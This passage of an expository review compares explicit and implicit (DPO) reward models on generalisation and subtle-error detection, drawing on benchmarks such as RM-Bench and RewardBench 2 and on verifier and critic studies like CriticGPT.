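$$\langle h_{\bar{y}},\ h_{y^+} - h_{y^-} \rangle$$

where $h$ is the internal representation of a response, including its prompt. Suppose one entry of $h$ measures agreement, and is 1 for "yes", −1 for "no", 0.8 for "sure" and −0.9 for "never". The difference between "yes" and "no" is 2, so the score of "sure" changes by +1.6 and that of "never" by −1.8. The explicit model has learned to rank two words it never trained on.

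Real training also changes the internal representations, so the researchers tested the argument by training both kinds of model to prefer agreement such as "A truthful reply is yes" to disagreement such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds ranked every original pair correctly. The explicit models also ranked every reworded pair correctly, but the implicit models got only 2% of them right.

A model that had learned nothing useful about the new wording should have scored about 50%. The score may have been much lower because both reworded agreements began with "My response would be", and two of the four original disagreements also began with "My". An implicit model that had learned to avoid opening with "My" would rank the new pairs backwards. The test used only two new wordings on each side, so a single misleading word could have a very large effect.

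The main experiments used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models was trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of right and wrong solutions to math problems. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
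| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, reworded | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
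| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| RewardMATH | New UltraFeedback pairs | 48.7 | 47.5 |

The reward models ranked more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, yet the implicit models can still get a third of new pairs wrong. The UltraFeedback results are weaker evidence about wording than they first appear, because rewording lowered accuracy by almost the same amount for the explicit models (6.5 points) as for the implicit ones (6.7), and translation lowered it more for the explicit models. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test pairs already express familiar content in new words, and that this is why the implicit models were less accurate even before the rewording.

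The scores of implicit models trained on RewardMATH fell from 97.2% to 51.5% on another set of mathematics problems, while those of explicit models stayed near 99%. But implicit models often did better than explicit ones when the subject changed, for example from chat to code, and the researchers did not determine why.

They also tested three other explanations. The first is that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They proved that it doesn't need to learn to write them. For a model to score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin $\delta$, its chance of writing a correct answer need not grow by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$, a margin of 0.01 is enough for a perfect ranking and gives a factor of about 2.7. A model that writes the correct answer once in a million attempts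 could therefore rank perfectly and still write it fewer than three times in a million.

An experiment with Hamiltonian cycles supported the proof. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route that visits each point in a network once and returns to the start. After training on 1,000 pairs of valid and invalid routes, a model with a billion parameters ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly by implicit reward. The explicit reward version scored 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when asked to write its own, so a model can learn to rank responses that it can't produce. The invalid routes may have been easy to spot, though. If they were random orderings of the ten points, about six of the ten steps in each would have joined unconnected points.

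The other two explanations concern how the score is calculated. An implicit reward uses the network's state at every token, not only the last, and subtracts a reference score. The gap remained when the researchers gave the explicit model the average of all its internal states and when they removed the reference score from the implicit one, but they ran these two checks on only one language model.

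### Small errors

The simplest ranking test pairs a strong model's answer with a weak model's, but a scorer can succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) mostly had the same model write both responses. For chat questions, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For each mathematics and code problem, they sampled many answers and kept one right and one wrong.

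In one example, the right answer states that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but it scored a longer version of the wrong answer 4.66.

A 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model trained with DPO correctly ranked 85.4% of the safety pairs in RM-Bench and 66.4% of the chat pairs, but only 51.4% of the mathematics pairs and 51.8% of the code pairs, about what guessing would achieve. The safety pairs are easy to tell apart because one response refuses and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the two responses may differ by a single wrong step.

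Liu and colleagues also compared DPO models with explicit reward models trained on the same data, and the DPO models scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher on all four datasets. This seems to contradict the result that explicit models generalise better, but the difference may come from the test material. Mathematics and code make up half of the RM-Bench average, while the training data was mostly chat, and implicit models did well in the later experiments when the subject changed. Lin and colleagues' tests stayed closer to ordinary chat and summaries.

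Scoring without the reference model lowered the DPO models' accuracy by 6 to 14 points. This is consistent with the later check, where the reference made little difference, because the models in that check were also trained without it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) asks scorers to find the one good response among four, which makes guessing less likely to succeed. Different parts of the test contain different kinds of fault, so we can compare results on obvious faults with results on small ones. The table shows results for the strongest reward model in the paper's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model used as a judge.

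| Fault in the three bad responses | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic or unresponsive | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Wrongly complies or refuses | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Factual errors, some deliberately subtle | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Wrong solution in mathematics or science | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Breaks one precise instruction | 66.3 | 61.9 |

The reward model did best on the most obvious faults and worst on answers that broke a rule such as avoiding the letter "u". Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in mathematics, perhaps because it could work through a problem before judging the answers. To detect some faults, a scorer may need to do a calculation that training against bad answers cannot replace.

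By June 2026 the best scores had hardly improved. *Skill-RM* (2026), which has a general model judge responses against a set of criteria, reached 85.0% on RewardBench 2, compared with 84.1% for the Skywork model. The Skywork model still scored slightly higher on RM-Bench, with 92.8% compared with 91.5%.

Some of the remaining errors may come from faulty tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mislabelled pairs in the original RewardBench, which based some labels on the overall win rates of the models that wrote the responses. In one pair, the task was to correct a faulty transcript. The response marked as better included a ten-item list and introduced new errors, while the one marked as worse was a clean correction. Tests can also be too easy. *ToolRM* (2025) found that the bad examples in an earlier test of software commands were too trivial for strong reward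 models, and built a harder version with 20 types of error.

### When style favours the wrong answer

RM-Bench includes each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. It compares every right version with every wrong one, which gives three levels of difficulty. In the easy pairs, the right answer is longer or has more formatting. In the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the wrong answer is longer or has more formatting.

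| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 13B trained with DPO | 86.9 | 66.7 | 37.7 |
| Best overall reward model in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR 10.7B chat model | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |

On hard pairs, where style and correctness conflict, the best reward model of 2024 did worse than chance, scoring 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. But a high score on hard pairs doesn't prove good judgement. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, which suggests that it simply preferred plainer answers. Normal pairs are a better test of whether a scorer detects the error itself.

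Newer reward models are much better at both. The strongest Skywork model averaged 92.8%, so it must have ranked at least 78% of the hard pairs correctly, even if it made no mistakes on the others. Its developers had selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. Increasing model size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters also helped, adding 15 points on the hard pairs and less than 2 on the easy ones.

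In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on a popular preference dataset, and it still ranked only 42.4% of the hard pairs correctly. They then estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on the easy, normal and hard pairs. They used these estimates to calculate new weights that should improve its results on the hard pairs but worsen them on the easy ones, and trained the model again.

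Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 56.6%, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy pairs and from 70.6% to 69.1% on the normal ones. The average of easy and hard barely changed, from 65.0% to 65.1%. The new weights therefore seem to have weakened the preference for elaborate answers without making the model better at finding errors. The researchers had also used RM-Bench itself to choose the weights. On RewardBench 2, which they had kept for validation, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

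### From a score to a verdict

Even a perfect ranking isn't enough to determine whether a single response is bad. The training loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt wouldn't change the loss. Training therefore doesn't set a score below which a response counts as bad.

A fixed cut-off could still work if the right answers to a question always scored close to each other and well above the wrong ones. RewardBench 2 tests for this with a set of 102 questions, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. A scorer does well if it rates every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the right answers. The Skywork model scored 81.2 on this set, and the best judge scored 90.6.

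The cut-off between good and bad responses is harder to find when the errors are small. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B reward model gives each response a separate score for correctness. In RM-Bench, these scores clearly separated good from bad responses only for safety. In mathematics and code, the scores of right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

A model can also be trained to judge answers directly. Razin and colleagues also tested a reward model that reads a question and an answer, followed by "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". After training on the RewardMATH pairs, it ranked 91.8% of RewardBench's mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 51.5% for the implicit model trained on the same data. On new UltraFeedback pairs, it ranked 71.4% correctly, compared with 64.6% for the implicit model.

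The model therefore learned to judge much better from the same rejected responses when training required it to give a verdict on them, which DPO never does. But the experiment measured ranking, by comparing the probability of "Yes" for two answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would judge a single answer correctly.

### Verifiers and critics

Systems built to find faults usually learn from more detailed feedback than a single verdict on each response. In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a verifier for mathematics on about 800,000 human labels. The labellers marked each step of a solution as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The team deliberately showed them solutions that the verifier at that stage rated highly despite a wrong final answer. When the trained verifier picked the best of many solutions to each problem, 78.2% of its choices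 were correct. A verifier that had learned only from final answers reached 72.4%, though the two had trained on different solutions.

OpenAI's 2024 model CriticGPT reviewed code. People inserted bugs into programs written by a language model and described each bug. The critic then wrote reviews, and people compared them, partly by whether they caught the inserted bug. For naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred the model's criticism to a human's 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported problems that didn't exist, an error that a ranking test can't reveal.

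More recent critics often learn from a stronger model instead of people. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes a small Qwen model trained to detect when an answer misreports a table. The critic first learned to imitate a stronger model's judgements, then was trained with reinforcement learning. Without the first stage, it produced malformed output, such as repeated judgement tags.

*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics for programming agents on feedback from Claude Opus 4.6 that named the type of error. One trained critic identified that an agent was repeating itself and using the wrong tool, and recommended rewriting the file another way. The agent submitted a correct patch ten steps later. In another task, an untrained critic flagged only a lack of testing, and the agent submitted a corrupted file. These are single cases from different tasks, but they show that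 a critic's feedback can contain much more information than a preference label.

| Training | Bad example | What the model learns about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | a rejected response | another response was preferred |
| Yes-or-no reward model | a rejected response | the answer is bad |
| Lightman's verifier | a convincing wrong solution | which step is the first wrong one |
| CriticGPT | a program with an inserted bug | which reviews describe the bug well |
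| *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* | an answer that misreports a table | a stronger model's judgement |
| *Steer, Don't Solve* | a failing programming agent | the type of error and what to do next |

A bug report on the zero-floor function could give an input on which it fails and identify the extra zero as the cause. A model trained on the DPO pair would have to infer both.

*MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and three step-level verifiers on faulty mathematics questions and answers. Even the best were far from perfect, and they were worse at identifying the type of error than at noticing that there was one. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested.

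Recent models seem less easily fooled by hidden faults than older ones. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), GPT-4 always picked the right summary of a news article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the alternatives were subtly wrong. *MedPRMBench* (2026) measured how well nine leading models found wrong steps in medical reasoning. On 700 harder cases, where the error left the final answer unchanged, their scores fell by an average of only 1.5 points. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, and the nine models had learned from far more than rejected responses.

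### Does training on subtle faults improve detection?

The most direct way to test whether subtle rejected responses produce a better detector would be to train models against rejected responses of varying subtlety, then ask each model whether new responses are faulty. None of the studies here did this with DPO, and such an experiment may not exist, so the evidence is indirect.

The training in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) comes close to what this question asks about. The task was to fill a gap in a program without inventing functions or libraries. Three language models compared each invented completion with the real one, and the researchers rated a pair as harder when more of the models preferred the invention. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 pairs of each difficulty, with the same mix of error types and programming languages. It filled the gap exactly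 right 32.7% of the time after training on the easy pairs, 37.4% after the medium ones and 37.7% after the hard ones.

Negatives that fooled at least some of the judges were clearly more useful, but the hardest ones added almost no extra benefit. However, the test measured what the model wrote, and a model can invent fewer functions without getting better at noticing invented ones in someone else's code.

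Lightman and colleagues came closer on detection with a smaller experiment. They compared verifiers trained mostly on convincing wrong solutions with verifiers trained on solutions chosen regardless of how convincing they were. Training mostly on convincing wrong solutions made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. This is the best evidence that subtle failures are better training material for a detector, but every solution had step-by-step labels, so the experiment doesn't show what verifiers would have learned from the same solutions if they had only been marked as rejected.

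Training on a variety of faults also seems to help. *SynClaimEval* (2025) trained models to check claims against long documents. With one exception, models trained on several types of false claim did better than those trained only on claims the document didn't support. A detector trained on one kind of subtle fault may therefore miss others.

Training on inserted faults also has limits. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training on reasoning with artificial errors did not get models to correct their own. In multiplication problems, the artificial errors included nearly all the mistakes that the model made naturally, so unrealistic errors don't seem to explain the failure there. In *BugPilot* (2025), programming agents learned more from bugs that other agents had created by accident than from bugs inserted on purpose, scoring 2%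 higher with half as many training examples. Both studies concern repair, which requires more than detection, so inserted errors might still teach a model to notice faults.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in programming, where tests can confirm which programs work. Researchers could train three copies of a model with DPO on the same prompts and chosen programs, with gibberish as the rejected responses for the first copy, plainly wrong programs for the second, and near misses for the third. A fourth copy would get the near misses together with a verdict and an input on which each one fails. All four would then write programs, rank unfamiliar near misses by implicit reward, and inspect single programs for bugs. The single programs should include plenty of correct ones, because otherwise a model that calls every program faulty would score well.
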